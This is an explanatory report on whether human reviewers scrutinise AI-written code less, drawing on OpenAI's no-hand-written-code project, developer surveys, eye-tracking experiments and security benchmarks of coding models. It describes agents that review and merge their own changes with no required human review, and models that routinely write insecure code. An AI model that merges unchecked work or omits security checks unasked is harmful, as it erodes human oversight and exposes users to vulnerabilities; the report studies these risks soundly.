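This argument is an inference from other settings. A volunteer in a flight simulator has to notice a clear signal in limited time while doing something else, whereas a code reviewer can spend an hour on one function and run the program, but usually has no signal that marks the error. Spinellis's post contains no measurements of people reviewing code. The theory also predicts only that people will check reliable automation less, not that they will spend the saved effort on the design, so evidence of complacency would not by itself show that attention had shifted.

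Spinellis and Monperrus agree that human reviewers are in a poor position to find errors in AI-written code. Monperrus concludes that people should stop trying, and Spinellis that they should be more vigilant. If the flight-simulator results apply to code review, urging vigilance probably won't be enough by itself. But simply asking reviewers to look for security problems has worked, which is a reason for some optimism.

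### A million lines that nobody had to read

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a team that moved its experts away from code. It describes how a team at OpenAI built a product with no hand-written code. Three engineers started with an empty project in late August 2025, and the team later grew to seven. Five months after the start, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had written about a million lines, including tests and documentation, which the team had merged in roughly 1,500 pull requests.

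"Humans may review pull requests, but aren't required to", Lopopolo writes. Agents reviewed almost all changes, including their own, and often merged them. The engineers decided what to build, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria, and worked out why agents had failed. They also put a lot of effort into the architecture. Each part of the program may depend on other parts only in a fixed order, and automated rules reject any change that breaks that order. The team cared much less about how the code within each part looked.

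A rough calculation supports Jain's premise about reading speed, at least for this team. A million lines in 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each. At the team's average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have had about 2,300 lines a day to read. Someone who did nothing else for eight hours could spend about 12 seconds on each line. The actual time per line was probably shorter, since agents must also have written lines that were later replaced.

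The engineers did read some of the code, so the phrase "0% human review" in the headline of Latent Space's interview with Lopopolo, *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, is an exaggeration. Lopopolo said in the interview that most human review now happens after the code is merged, and he compared himself to the technical lead of a 500-person organisation who reads a representative sample. In the early months the team had to pay very close attention to the code because the agent kept producing badly structured software. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning it up until they gave that job to agents too. A person still tries out the application before each release.

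Attention clearly shifted from implementation to design here, but the project was also a deliberate experiment. Lopopolo had banned himself from writing code because he wanted to find out what agents could do. The product was an application in internal testing, and he agreed with his interviewer that it was not infrastructure that needs near-constant uptime. He warned that the approach might not suit other projects.

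The team had the agent write its own smaller versions of some public code libraries instead of using the originals, a practice that deserves particular caution in security-critical software. Lopopolo said the smaller versions are easier for a security agent to inspect and change. His interviewer objected that public libraries contain fixes for mistakes other people have already made, and Lopopolo agreed that a team that replaces one is "back to zero" and has to rebuild its confidence in the code.

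Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, noted in *Harness Engineering* (2026) that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain software. She also wrote that Lopopolo's account lacked any "verification of functionality and behaviour". This is slightly unfair, because he describes agents that run the application to reproduce a bug and confirm the fix. But he doesn't say how many defects or vulnerabilities reached users, so readers can't tell from his account whether unread code was any less safe.

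### What engineers report

OpenAI's team is an extreme case. Four studies from the summer and autumn of 2025 asked more typical users of AI how they work, or watched them work. These are Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews; *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025); Anthropic's *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025); and Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), the source of the 42% estimate of AI's share of code.

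| Study | Participants | Fieldwork | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | 17 interviewed | July–August 2025 | Regular users of coding agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company |
| Anthropic | 132 surveyed, 53 of them interviewed | August 2025 | The company's own engineers and researchers |
| Huang and colleagues | 13 observed, 99 surveyed | August–October 2025 | Developers with at least three years' experience |
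| Sonar | 1,149 surveyed | October 2025 | People in technology jobs who had used AI at work in the past year |

The participants mostly wanted to keep control of the design. Anthropic's employees consistently said they kept high-level thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that needed taste or knowledge of the organisation. Eleven of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed wrote or revised the plan for their task, and the other two were only fixing bugs. In the survey, 23 people said agents were unsuited to high-level planning, while 13 said they were suited to it. But the share of Anthropic's sessions with its coding agent that involved design or planning had already risen from 1% in February 2025 to about 10% in August.

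This doesn't establish that attention to the code fell, since experts presumably controlled the design before AI too. Some evidence suggests that people who used to write code now spend more time reading it. One Anthropic employee estimated that at least 70% of their work had shifted to reviewing and revising code. An engineer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study sometimes reviewed an agent's code more strictly than a person's. Another read and approved every line because colleagues in meetings rely on him to know exactly how the code works.

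Huang and colleagues found that nine of the 13 developers they observed, all working within their own expertise, carefully reviewed every change an agent made. Researchers were watching over a video call and asking questions, which may have made the developers more careful than usual. Three of the others were working on unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily read the code. They watched what the agent decided to do and tried out the resulting program. One of them was building a login system and checked it through its user interface, where a reset link that works twice or a missing permission check would be easy to overlook. His session is the closest example in the four studies of the situation people worry about, but a single 45-minute session is weak evidence about anyone's habits, and he may have reviewed the code later.

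Sonar asked a much larger group whether they agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it" (saving it to the project's history). 48% agreed "completely" and another 27% agreed "somewhat". Sonar counts only the first group when it reports that only 48% of developers always check. It is hard to know what somewhat agreeing with "always" means. "Check" is also vague, because a respondent could have read every line, run the tests or used a scanner such as Sonar's.

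Wording is also a problem in Anthropic's survey. More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" between 0% and 20% of their work to Claude, which does not necessarily mean that they check nearly everything. Anthropic acknowledges that some respondents may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all and others to mean light checking. The answer bands were also wide. In the questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, the lowest option for a question about the following year is 0–20%, so someone who delegates nothing gives the same answer as someone who delegates a fifth of their work.

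### What people do instead of reading

The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues are more useful here because the participants explained how they decide that an agent's work is good enough. Several treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. One said "I just look at the plan" and that he didn't care what happened in between. Others relied on test results, which are quicker to read than code. One developer thought people could ignore the code completely if they took full responsibility for the tests. Participants also skimmed lists of functions or summaries that the agent had written.

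Reviewers who read the plan instead of the code assume that the code follows the plan. An implementation logic error breaks that assumption, so these reviewers can catch one only through the tests. These interviews are the best available description of how experts could stop paying attention to low-level logic while still feeling that they are supervising the agent. With 17 participants, the interviews can't establish how common this habit is. The participants also gave agents fairly small tasks, and several supervised prototypes much more loosely than production software.

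One interviewee had released a feature written in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit", he said. In a survey he would count as a careful reviewer, but he also admitted that he was not qualified to judge Go code, so his review would probably have missed any error that depends on how the language works.

Anthropic's employees said their trust in Claude grew gradually, which fits the research on automation. One compared it to using Google Maps, at first only for unknown routes and eventually for the daily commute. Some worried that they would lose the skills they need to supervise Claude. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", and it closely resembles Bainbridge's argument about operators. Others were not worried, and one said the skills would come back if they were needed.

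Sonar's respondents were more suspicious. Only 4% completely agreed that they trust AI code to be functionally correct, and 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. Asked to compare reviewing AI-written code with reviewing a colleague's, 38% said AI code takes more effort and 27% said it takes less. If people become complacent mainly about automation they trust, reviewers in 2025 may have been less at risk than reviewers of today's more capable agents.

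### What they say about security

None of the four studies asked security engineers whether they read the design, the code or both, so the studies provide only indirect evidence on whether experts' attention has moved in security-critical software.

Sonar asked whether teams had changed their approach to code security because of AI. The largest group, 37%, chose an answer that began "We are more rigorous in our reviews", and 31% were still working out what to change. A minority said they had become less rigorous and less hands-on. These answers are limited evidence against the claim that experts have stopped looking, because a team could become more rigorous by adding a scanner or discussing the design for longer, without anyone reading more code.

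In Huang and colleagues' survey, five people said security-critical code was unsuitable for agents and two said it was suitable. People who don't use agents for such code have no AI-written security code to neglect. But seven mentions among 99 people are too few to generalise from, and Sonar found that 58% of its respondents' teams used AI for business-critical or mission-critical software.

In Anthropic's records, 48.9% of its security team's sessions with the company's coding agent were about understanding code, in particular what unfamiliar code meant for security. These engineers were still concerned with the implementation, though with an AI system's help, and the records don't show how much of the code they read themselves. One security engineer recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind that a talented but inexperienced colleague might propose.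 The engineer needed experience to recognise the danger, and had to look at the proposal to do so.

### How far to trust these accounts

People's descriptions of their own work are good evidence that a practice exists and of why they do it. Some teams have deliberately stopped reading code, and some engineers treat a plan or a test result as a substitute. These admissions are unflattering, so people had little reason to invent them. Claims to read everything are more doubtful, because Anthropic's survey was not anonymous and most of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants were talking to a researcher from their own employer. Even honest answers can be wrong, as the file-order experiment showed.

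Many of the publishers also have something to sell. Sonar sells tools that check code, and in its report it calls verification the new bottleneck and ends with a chapter on its own product. Both Sonar and CodeRabbit, the AI-review company that paid for the survey Kerner reported, gain if readers believe human reviewers are overwhelmed. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the agents that write the code, and Microsoft, which employs Dhanorkar and colleagues, owns the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. These interests don't make the findings false, and Anthropic published several that are unflattering to its product.

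The bigger problem is that none of these studies recorded how the same people reviewed code before they had AI, so none measured directly whether their attention moved. Sonar's respondents had to judge the change from memory.

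## Experiments on where reviewers look

An eye tracker is a camera, usually fixed to the bottom of the screen, that estimates many times a second where a person is looking. Software then matches each point to a line of code. This method doesn't rely on what reviewers remember about their habits or are willing to admit.

Researchers divide the eye-tracking recording into fixations and saccades. During a *fixation*, the eye rests on one spot, typically for at least 200 milliseconds, and the person takes in what is there. A *saccade* is the quick jump to the next spot. Researchers add up the durations of the fixations on a function to measure how long a reviewer looked at it. Saccade length is a rougher sign of how the reviewer read, since people make longer jumps when they skim than when they read line by line.

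Fixation length and saccade length are both open to interpretation. A long fixation could mean care or confusion. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, treat short saccades as a sign of thorough reading, whereas Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, expected them from distrustful reviewers who were searching inefficiently. An eye tracker also cannot separate attention to design from attention to implementation when one line of code involves both. Someone looking at the line that sends a password-reset email might be checking the address or wondering whether email is a safe way to reset a password.

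### Reviewers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written

Khojah and colleagues asked 32 people from 20 software organisations to review four Python files of about 77 lines each, laid out as pull requests. Humans had written all the code before October 2021, but the researchers labelled parts of it as the work of a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI. Each label gave a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Each participant saw labels in two of the four files, and which two varied from person to person. The researchers could therefore compare how reviewers looked at the same lines with and without a label, and attribute any difference to what they believed about the code.

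The label made reviewers look for longer. The researchers estimated its effect on fixation time at 0.33 on a log scale, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.56. Taken on its own, this estimate means about 39% more time (*e*^0.33 ≈ 1.39), with an interval from roughly 9% to 75%.

The effect varied with the length and complexity of the code. Reviewers spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on a 25-line function when it had the label, and about 5 seconds (33%) longer on a six-line passage with nested conditions. On very short or simple passages, the label made almost no difference. This suggests that reviewers were not just spending the extra time reading the label, because that would have added a similar amount of time on the short passages.

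The label hardly changed saccade length (estimate 0.01, interval −0.07 to 0.10). Reviewers' eyes moved about 85 to 110 pixels at a time with or without it. Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent longer on the labelled code but were no more thorough, although many reviewers said in interviews that they had been. This seems a little harsh, because someone who reads a function twice at the same pace makes jumps of the same length both times, and most people would count the second reading as an extra check.

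It is unclear whether the extra looking helped participants find faults. The researchers planted faults in the files, such as a wrong variable or a wrong function call, but they did not measure how many of these faults participants found. They also told participants that their performance would not be assessed.

In the interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said they had applied the same criteria to all the code. The other 12 had changed their criteria. Those who trusted AI more expected it to get the logic right, so they looked for quality problems, such as code that was hard to read or didn't match the rest of the project. Those who trusted it less looked for logical errors. One developer thought that automated tests and style checkers would catch a typical human mistake, but that AI-written code might pass them and "still be logically wrong".

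For security, what reviewers look for may matter more than how long they look. Code can be easy to read and still never mark a reset link as used. If people come to trust AI more as it improves, they may look for untidiness and miss errors in the implementation logic, even if they spend as long on the code as before. This is speculative, because only 12 people changed their criteria and their eye movements did not differ consistently from everyone else's.

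The recordings give another reason to be careful with surveys. A test manager who trusted AI more than human programmers reported paying little attention to labelled code unless there was time to spare, but the eye tracker showed this person spending more time on it.

Fourteen participants used the prompt in the label. Five treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between it and the code to check whether the AI had followed it. Seven treated it as documentation, typically reading it first to understand what the code was for, and two did both. Comparing code with a prompt is a good way to find implementation logic errors, but a short prompt leaves out details, as a short ticket does.

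The experiment cannot show whether experts shift their attention from code to design, because the participants had no design to look at. They received four short files, without a specification or tests, and had up to ten minutes for each. Only one of the 32 participants was a security engineer. They also knew that a camera was recording their eyes, which may have made them more careful than they are at work.

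The result bears on the dilution of attention. If AI doubles the amount of code a team has to review, and reviewers spend 60% longer on each function because they know AI wrote it, reviewing everything would take 3.2 times as long. A team without those hours would have to give up the extra care, and probably some of the care it took before.

### When reviewers had something else to look at

Earlier experiments gave people tests or instructions as well as code. In 2020, Bertram and colleagues had ten students review six bug fixes for JFreeChart, an open-source library for drawing charts. The students could browse the whole project, including its unit tests, which are small programs that check that one piece of code works correctly. The researchers randomly labelled three fixes as written by an automatic repair tool and the other three as written by a human programmer.

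When a fix was labeled as machine-written, the students looked less at the code and more at the tests. The label did not significantly affect how long they took, how often they accepted a fix or how often they decided correctly. They rated fixes labeled as human-written as more readable, but said they would be more comfortable giving a critical task to the machine.

This is the clearest case in these experiments of attention moving away from the implementation, although it moved to the tests, not the design. Some developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed relied on tests in a similar way. Khojah and colleagues supplied no tests, so their participants could not have done the same.

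Ten students are too few to establish much, and the effect may not be specific to machine authors. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) gave 37 students bug fixes from the same project, with labels for how urgent each fix was and how senior its human author was. These labels also changed where students looked. They looked more at the relevant tests when a fix was labelled urgent, and more at the relevant code when it was labelled as a senior developer's work. Neither label significantly affected their accuracy. The paper's description of its method includes a few lines about a different experiment, so its details warrant some caution.

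Another 2020 experiment, *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* by Huang, Leach and colleagues, combined eye tracking with brain imaging and found that people were less likely to accept changes from machines. The students in Bertram and colleagues' experiment showed no such reluctance, so even the direction of reviewers' bias was uncertain before modern coding assistants arrived.

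In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, mostly students, three small Java programs containing faulty code written by GitHub Copilot, and asked them to find and repair the bugs. They told half of the participants that Copilot had written the code. This group repaired 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the other group, and spent about 23% more time in eye fixations.

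This is some evidence that the extra looking Khojah and colleagues measured is useful, but it is weak, because knowing where the code came from may also have led people to expect certain kinds of mistakes. Participants called one bug, which gave a lion feathers, "ridiculous" and didn't think a human programmer would have written it.

Eleven of the 14 people in the uninformed group never realised that AI had written the code. Reviewers may therefore give AI-written code no extra attention when a colleague submits it under their own name.

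The informed group also spent less time on each task's instructions, 49 seconds compared with 67. The instructions explained the task and gave some of the values the code had to use, so they are the closest thing in these experiments to a design document. On this measure, knowing that AI had written the code drew people away from the design, which is the opposite of the worry. But the comments used to prompt Copilot appeared beside the code and contained most of the same information, so people may have read it there.

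In interviews, some of Tang and colleagues' participants said they concentrated on the logic or structure of AI-written code because they expected Copilot to get the syntax and details right. If people reviewing code from today's agents do this, they may find more implementation logic errors and leave more local coding errors to static analysis. There is little behavioural evidence for this shift in attention. Participants who knew about Copilot used search and navigation tools more often, which the researchers suggest may reflect a focus on high-level logic, but the difference could be due to chance.

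Al Madi (2022), in *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, found that students paid less attention to code when they worked with AI than with a human partner. He asked 21 students to program a Minesweeper game, partly with Copilot and partly with a human partner, and obtained usable eye-tracking data from 15 of them. With Copilot, they looked at each word or symbol of code for 585 milliseconds on average, compared with 696 when they were typing with a human partner and 664 when they were watching the partner type. Al Madi interprets this as a warning about complacency.

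Dilution could also explain the result. In the same amount of time, students produced an average of 19 lines of code with Copilot, 11 when they typed with a partner, and 15 when they watched.

The tasks also differed. Khojah et al. and Tang et al. asked people to check code, while Al Madi's students were trying to build a game. Working with a coding agent involves both checking and building, so an engineer might read a colleague's AI-written pull request suspiciously but accept an agent's work on their own project after barely looking at it.

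### Following an AI reviewer's comments

AI can also direct attention by reviewing code before a person does. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* with 29 participants, 28 of whom worked as professional developers. The researchers planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs and analysed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. Participants had no review to start from in the first condition, a review by OpenAI's GPT-4 in the second, and a review listing every planted problem in the third. The researchers prepared this last review to imitate a future tool that misses nothing, and told participants it was automatically generated.

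| Starting point | Problems reported per review | Typical share of planted problems found | Different lines commented on, all reviews together | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI review | 7.7 | 50% | 484 | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 11.8 | 50% | 371 | 56 minutes |
| Complete review | 9.6 | 100% | 407 | 57 minutes |

Reviewers who started from an AI review mostly stayed with the lines it had flagged, while those who worked alone commented on a wider range of lines and found problems in different places from one another. GPT-4's review led participants to report more problems, but the extra ones were mostly minor. It didn't help them find more of the planted problems, which two outside developers rated as the most severe. It didn't save time either; reviews with AI took longer on average, though that difference could be due to chance.

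GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted problems on average, and people working alone typically found about half. If the AI and the human had found problems independently, together they would have found about 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.5). They actually found about half, so the human added very little to GPT-4's list. The 71% estimate is probably too high, because people and AI are likely to find many of the same easy problems, but the gap is still large.

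A team therefore can't assume that an AI reviewer adds its full catch rate to a human reviewer's, at least if the human reads the AI's comments first. The AI might catch some errors the expert would have missed while causing the expert to miss others.

Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which an earlier reviewer's comments also helped later reviewers find particular types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked.

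The researchers acknowledge that the experiment may be too small for reliable conclusions, and it has other limits. Most of the planted problems, such as duplicated code, made the code harder to maintain but were not security flaws. GPT-4 is also far behind the models available in late 2026. It missed a severe error in which a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16. A better AI reviewer would flag more of the serious errors, so people who followed its comments would miss fewer of them.

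But the errors that a better AI reviewer misses are the hardest to find, and flight-simulator research on automation suggests that people may search less carefully for them if the AI is usually right. This experiment could not test that with the complete review, because that review left no planted problems for people to find.

Tufano and colleagues called for replications. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) examined a related question with a newer model but did not repeat the earlier measurements. They had ten employees of the Swedish company WirelessCar each review two of its pull requests with an assistant based on OpenAI's o4-mini. In one review, the assistant gave its findings at the start. In the other, it waited for questions, partly because the researchers knew that highlighted lines could distract reviewers from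 other problems.

The participants generally preferred to have the findings first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. One engineer worried about the effect Tufano and colleagues had measured, saying "maybe I could miss something else", and suggested looking for problems unaided before asking the AI whether there were any more. Tufano and colleagues likewise recommend an AI review only after the manual one. That order seems sensible for security-critical code, though it wouldn't save reviewers time, and neither study tested whether it catches more errors.

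Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, found that Copilot's review feature mostly commented on minor issues such as style and typos, and often missed serious vulnerabilities such as SQL injection. A person who followed the comments from the version they tested would have spent much of the review on lines that didn't matter for security.

### Early experiments on writing code with an assistant

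Two early experiments measured how secure people's code was when they wrote it with AI, but did not track where they looked. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues gave some participants an assistant based on codex-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model for writing code. One task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a permitted folder, a check that programmers can easily omit or get wrong. Participants with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without it, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Among assistant users, those who trusted it less and put more effort into their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities.

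Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2023) found a much smaller effect in *Lost at C*. They asked 58 students to program a shopping list in C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make. Students with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one. The assistant therefore did less harm in low-level code than in the other experiment, although the two experiments differed in too many ways to compare directly.

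Perry and colleagues' finding of false confidence is relevant to attention because someone who is sure that code is secure has little reason to reread it. But the model they studied is now several generations old. In *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier accepted the result for "today's programmers using today's AI assistants" but said nobody knew what would be true a few months later.

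Researchers still build on the result. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), an experiment with 400 AI-generated web applications, draws on it for the premise that users get whatever the AI produces by default if nobody states a security requirement. That may well be true, but an experiment with codex-davinci-002 is poor evidence for it in 2026. The models have changed, and people's confidence may have too, given that Sonar's respondents in 2025 were quite suspicious of AI-written code.

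### The arrangement these experiments leave out

The participants in these experiments were mostly unfamiliar with the code, had a single task, and worked with programs or changes small enough to review in one sitting. None of the experiments tested the worrying case, in which an expert designs a system, gives the design to an AI agent and then decides how much of the resulting code to read. That expert may expect the code to follow the design and has other things to do.

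The experiments therefore don't directly test whether experts shift their attention from implementation to design. They do count against a simpler explanation for such a shift, that people automatically look less closely at code they believe AI wrote. When researchers asked professionals to review code, labeling it as AI-written made them look at it longer. If experts on real teams read less AI-written code, the likelier reasons are that there is too much of it, they have come to trust the agent's work, or their team has told them they don't need to read it.

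The need for laboratory equipment is one obstacle to observing this in real work, and a new tool may help. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an open-source prototype from the software company JetBrains that uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer looks at and for how long. A companion program records the developer's conversations with an AI assistant, where much of the planning now takes place. The paper does not yet report any findings about attention.

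## Laboratory tests of the errors in AI-written code

Reviewers miss errors, and how much that matters depends on which errors the code contains. Laboratory tests can compare models fairly because every model gets the same tasks, usually with no mention of security. But the results depend on which mistakes the tasks make likely and which the researchers' method can detect.

Static analysis finds lines that match a known bad pattern. An attack test runs prepared attacks against the program, which produces fewer false alarms than static analysis but finds only the flaws those attacks target. Formal verification proves mathematically that some input would cause a particular fault. None of these methods can find a missing permission check unless somebody has specified who should have permission.

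### Four familiar weaknesses

Veracode, which sells security testing, gives models 80 small programming tasks and scans their code with static analysis. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found that the code passed 56% of the time on average. Of the 11 new models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, passing 68% of the time, and six scored between 50% and 53%. The previous year's best model had scored 72%, according to Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026).

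The test covers four types of weakness, and pass rates vary widely among them. Models passed 87% of the time on cryptography, where the mistake is to choose a broken encryption method, and 83% of the time on SQL injection. They passed only 15% of the time on cross-site scripting and 12% on log injection, in which an attacker uses a line break in the input to add a false entry to the program's log. The overall average therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

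The four kinds of error in Veracode's test are usually local coding errors, so the test cannot reveal a design flaw or an implementation logic error such as a reset link that works twice. Veracode also benefits if readers believe that AI-written code needs more testing.

Independent researchers got a similar result for log injection by attacking the code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested single functions written by 32 models, ranging from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Log injection remained very common in all seven model families. The typical mistake was to write the user's message into the log without removing line breaks.

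The two tests differ on whether newer models do better. Veracode reports that its average has barely changed, whereas Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the newest main model in every family wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did. Among the newest main models, the share of answers that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests used different tasks, and Veracode's average combines models from many makers, so it could stay flat while some makers' models improved.

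Newer models also made some mistakes that their predecessors had avoided. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote code with integer overflows, in which a number becomes too large for the space that holds it. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did.

The choice of programming language sometimes mattered more than the model. One task was to check the digital signature on a token, a piece of data that can prove a user has logged in. Across all 32 models, 73% of the working answers in Go were insecure, compared with 4% in Python. The insecure programs in other languages did not specify which signature method to accept. The Python library will not read a token unless the programmer specifies one, so it can prevent this error even if nobody reads the code.

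### The same functions by people and by AI

A vulnerability rate for AI-written code is hard to interpret without a human rate to compare it with. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 human-written functions from open-source projects. They gave three models each function's description and opening line, asked them to write the rest, and scanned the human and AI versions with the static-analysis tool Semgrep. The models were old or small: GPT-3.5-turbo for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C, and DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder for all three languages.

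| Language | Human functions with a finding | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

In the Python and Java tests, AI produced 1.4 to 6.5 times as many vulnerable samples as people did, according to the paper's summary. That range leaves out Qwen2.5-Coder's Python code, which had only 3% more vulnerable samples than the human code. The 6.5 figure comes from DeepSeek-Coder's Java code, where about 62% of the findings were leftover debugging code or sensitive information in logs. These are real weaknesses, but they are often less dangerous than flaws that let an attacker break in.

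In C, AI code had 23% to 51% fewer classic buffer overflows than human code. In these errors, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The AI functions were also much shorter, averaging 7 to 15 lines compared with 26 for the human ones, so the lower count does not by itself show that AI handles memory more safely. A rough calculation from the paper's averages gives 3.9 buffer overflows per thousand lines of human code and 4.1 to 8.5 per thousand lines of AI code.

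Counting errors per function is fairer if the short version does the same job as the long one. But the researchers did not test whether the AI functions worked, and they suspect the models left out error handling and unusual cases.

The AI-written C code also had more race conditions than the human code, with between 3,739 and 6,593 compared with 3,089. Chromium OS reviewers were relatively good at catching this kind of error.

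Improta and colleagues also tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. In Python, 28.0% of its answers had a security finding, compared with 15.5% of the human versions. The gap was smaller in C (46.5% against 40.0%), and the gap in Java could have been due to chance. The researchers had picked these tasks because earlier models did badly on them, which biases the comparison against AI.

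Semgrep looks for suspicious patterns, and each sample was a single function taken out of its program. A function on its own rarely shows who should be allowed to use it, so the comparison provides little evidence on whether AI is more likely than people to forget a permission check.

### Proving that a calculation can go wrong

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, gave 500 security-sensitive prompts to each of seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. They judged 55.8% of the resulting programs vulnerable. The average vulnerability rate was 87% for tasks involving integer arithmetic, 67% for memory allocation, 56% for handling input, 44% for authentication and 25% for cryptography.

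The researchers used formal verification for some of these findings. A program called Z3 searches for numbers that make a mathematical statement true, such as "this calculation overflows", and any number it finds proves that the overflow can happen.

Their main example is a C program that stores a list of whole numbers. Each number takes 4 bytes of memory, so the program multiplies the length of the list by 4 and requests that many bytes. Suppose the program keeps the result in 32 bits, which can hold values up to 4,294,967,295. A larger result starts again from zero, like a car's mileage counter that has run out of digits.

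An attacker could then submit a list with a stated length of 1,073,741,825. The program should request 4,294,967,300 bytes, but the counter wraps around and it requests only 4, enough for one number. It then tries to store more than a billion. The rest overwrite memory that the program uses for other things, which could crash it or let the attacker take control of it. Checking first that the list is not too long would prevent this, but none of the seven models consistently included the check.

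This is a local coding error, because a reader can see the risky multiplication in a single line.

However, the proof assumes that nothing earlier in the program limits the length of the list and that the program calculates sizes in 32 bits. On most modern computers, C programs calculate memory sizes in 64 bits, which is enough to hold the correct answer. The program might still crash when it requests 4 gigabytes, but it would not receive too little memory. This danger is more likely on small devices with 32-bit processors.

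Only 1,055 of the study's findings have a mathematical proof, and the others are pattern matches. Blain and Noiseux built attacks for seven findings they had selected, and six of the attacks worked. They wrote the prompts to invite particular mistakes, so the 87% figure does not mean that 87% of AI-written arithmetic is dangerous. The "authentication" figure is about weak protection of stored passwords, not about whether a login system lets the wrong person in. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI and used its analysis tool, so they have an interest in showing that formal verification is necessary.

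### Attacks on larger pieces of software

The tests so far used small pieces of code, but people now give coding agents much larger jobs. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each task, they removed the vulnerable function, file or larger section of a program, along with anything that would reveal the answer, and asked an agent to write the missing code. The agent received a detailed description of what the code should do, with no mention of security. The researchers then tested whether the program worked and tried to exploit the original vulnerability.

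The researchers tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3. The agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Fable 5 did best on security, writing code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of the tasks, while the others did so for 16.4% to 24.7%. Every task is based on a place where a vulnerability had already occurred, and the researchers favoured difficult cases, so these figures are not estimates for everyday programming.

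The results for different types of weakness are more informative. The table combines all six agents.

| What secure code had to do | Vulnerabilities tested | Attempts that were working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Use memory safely | 24 | 34.3% |
| Keep file access within permitted folders | 24 | 24.3% |
| Prevent input from running as a command | 40 | 23.9% |
| Load stored objects safely | 7 | 19.0% |
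| Let only permitted users act | 24 | 18.3% |
| Reject invalid input | 16 | 14.6% |
| Refuse to contact forbidden network addresses | 7 | 2.4% |
| Withhold information a user should not see | 8 | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that agents often include local checks, such as memory limits, as part of writing good code, but rarely add a security rule that the description leaves out, such as which data to withhold. This explanation fits the top and bottom of the table well, but the differences in the middle are modest. The two lowest rates come from only 15 vulnerabilities. However, only one of the 144 attempts at withholding information succeeded, so that result is unlikely to be due to chance.

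Agents also made local errors that their own tests missed. In one task, Kimi-K3 had to write code that imports uploaded files in YAML, a text format for storing data. It wrote 207 lines and 33 checks of its own, and the code passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests. But the code failed all four security tests because it used a YAML library's default method of reading files, which lets an uploaded file create objects inside the program. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe method. The mistake was in one line, but a reviewer would have to know the library to recognise it.

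The researchers then repeated the test with four of the agents and added a sentence asking for secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max improved by about 16 percentage points each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by only about one. But the added sentence hardly helped agents work out which information to withhold or which addresses to refuse.

Blain and Noiseux gave security instructions to five older models and saw a much smaller improvement, of four percentage points. Newer models may be better at acting on such instructions, though the tasks also differed.

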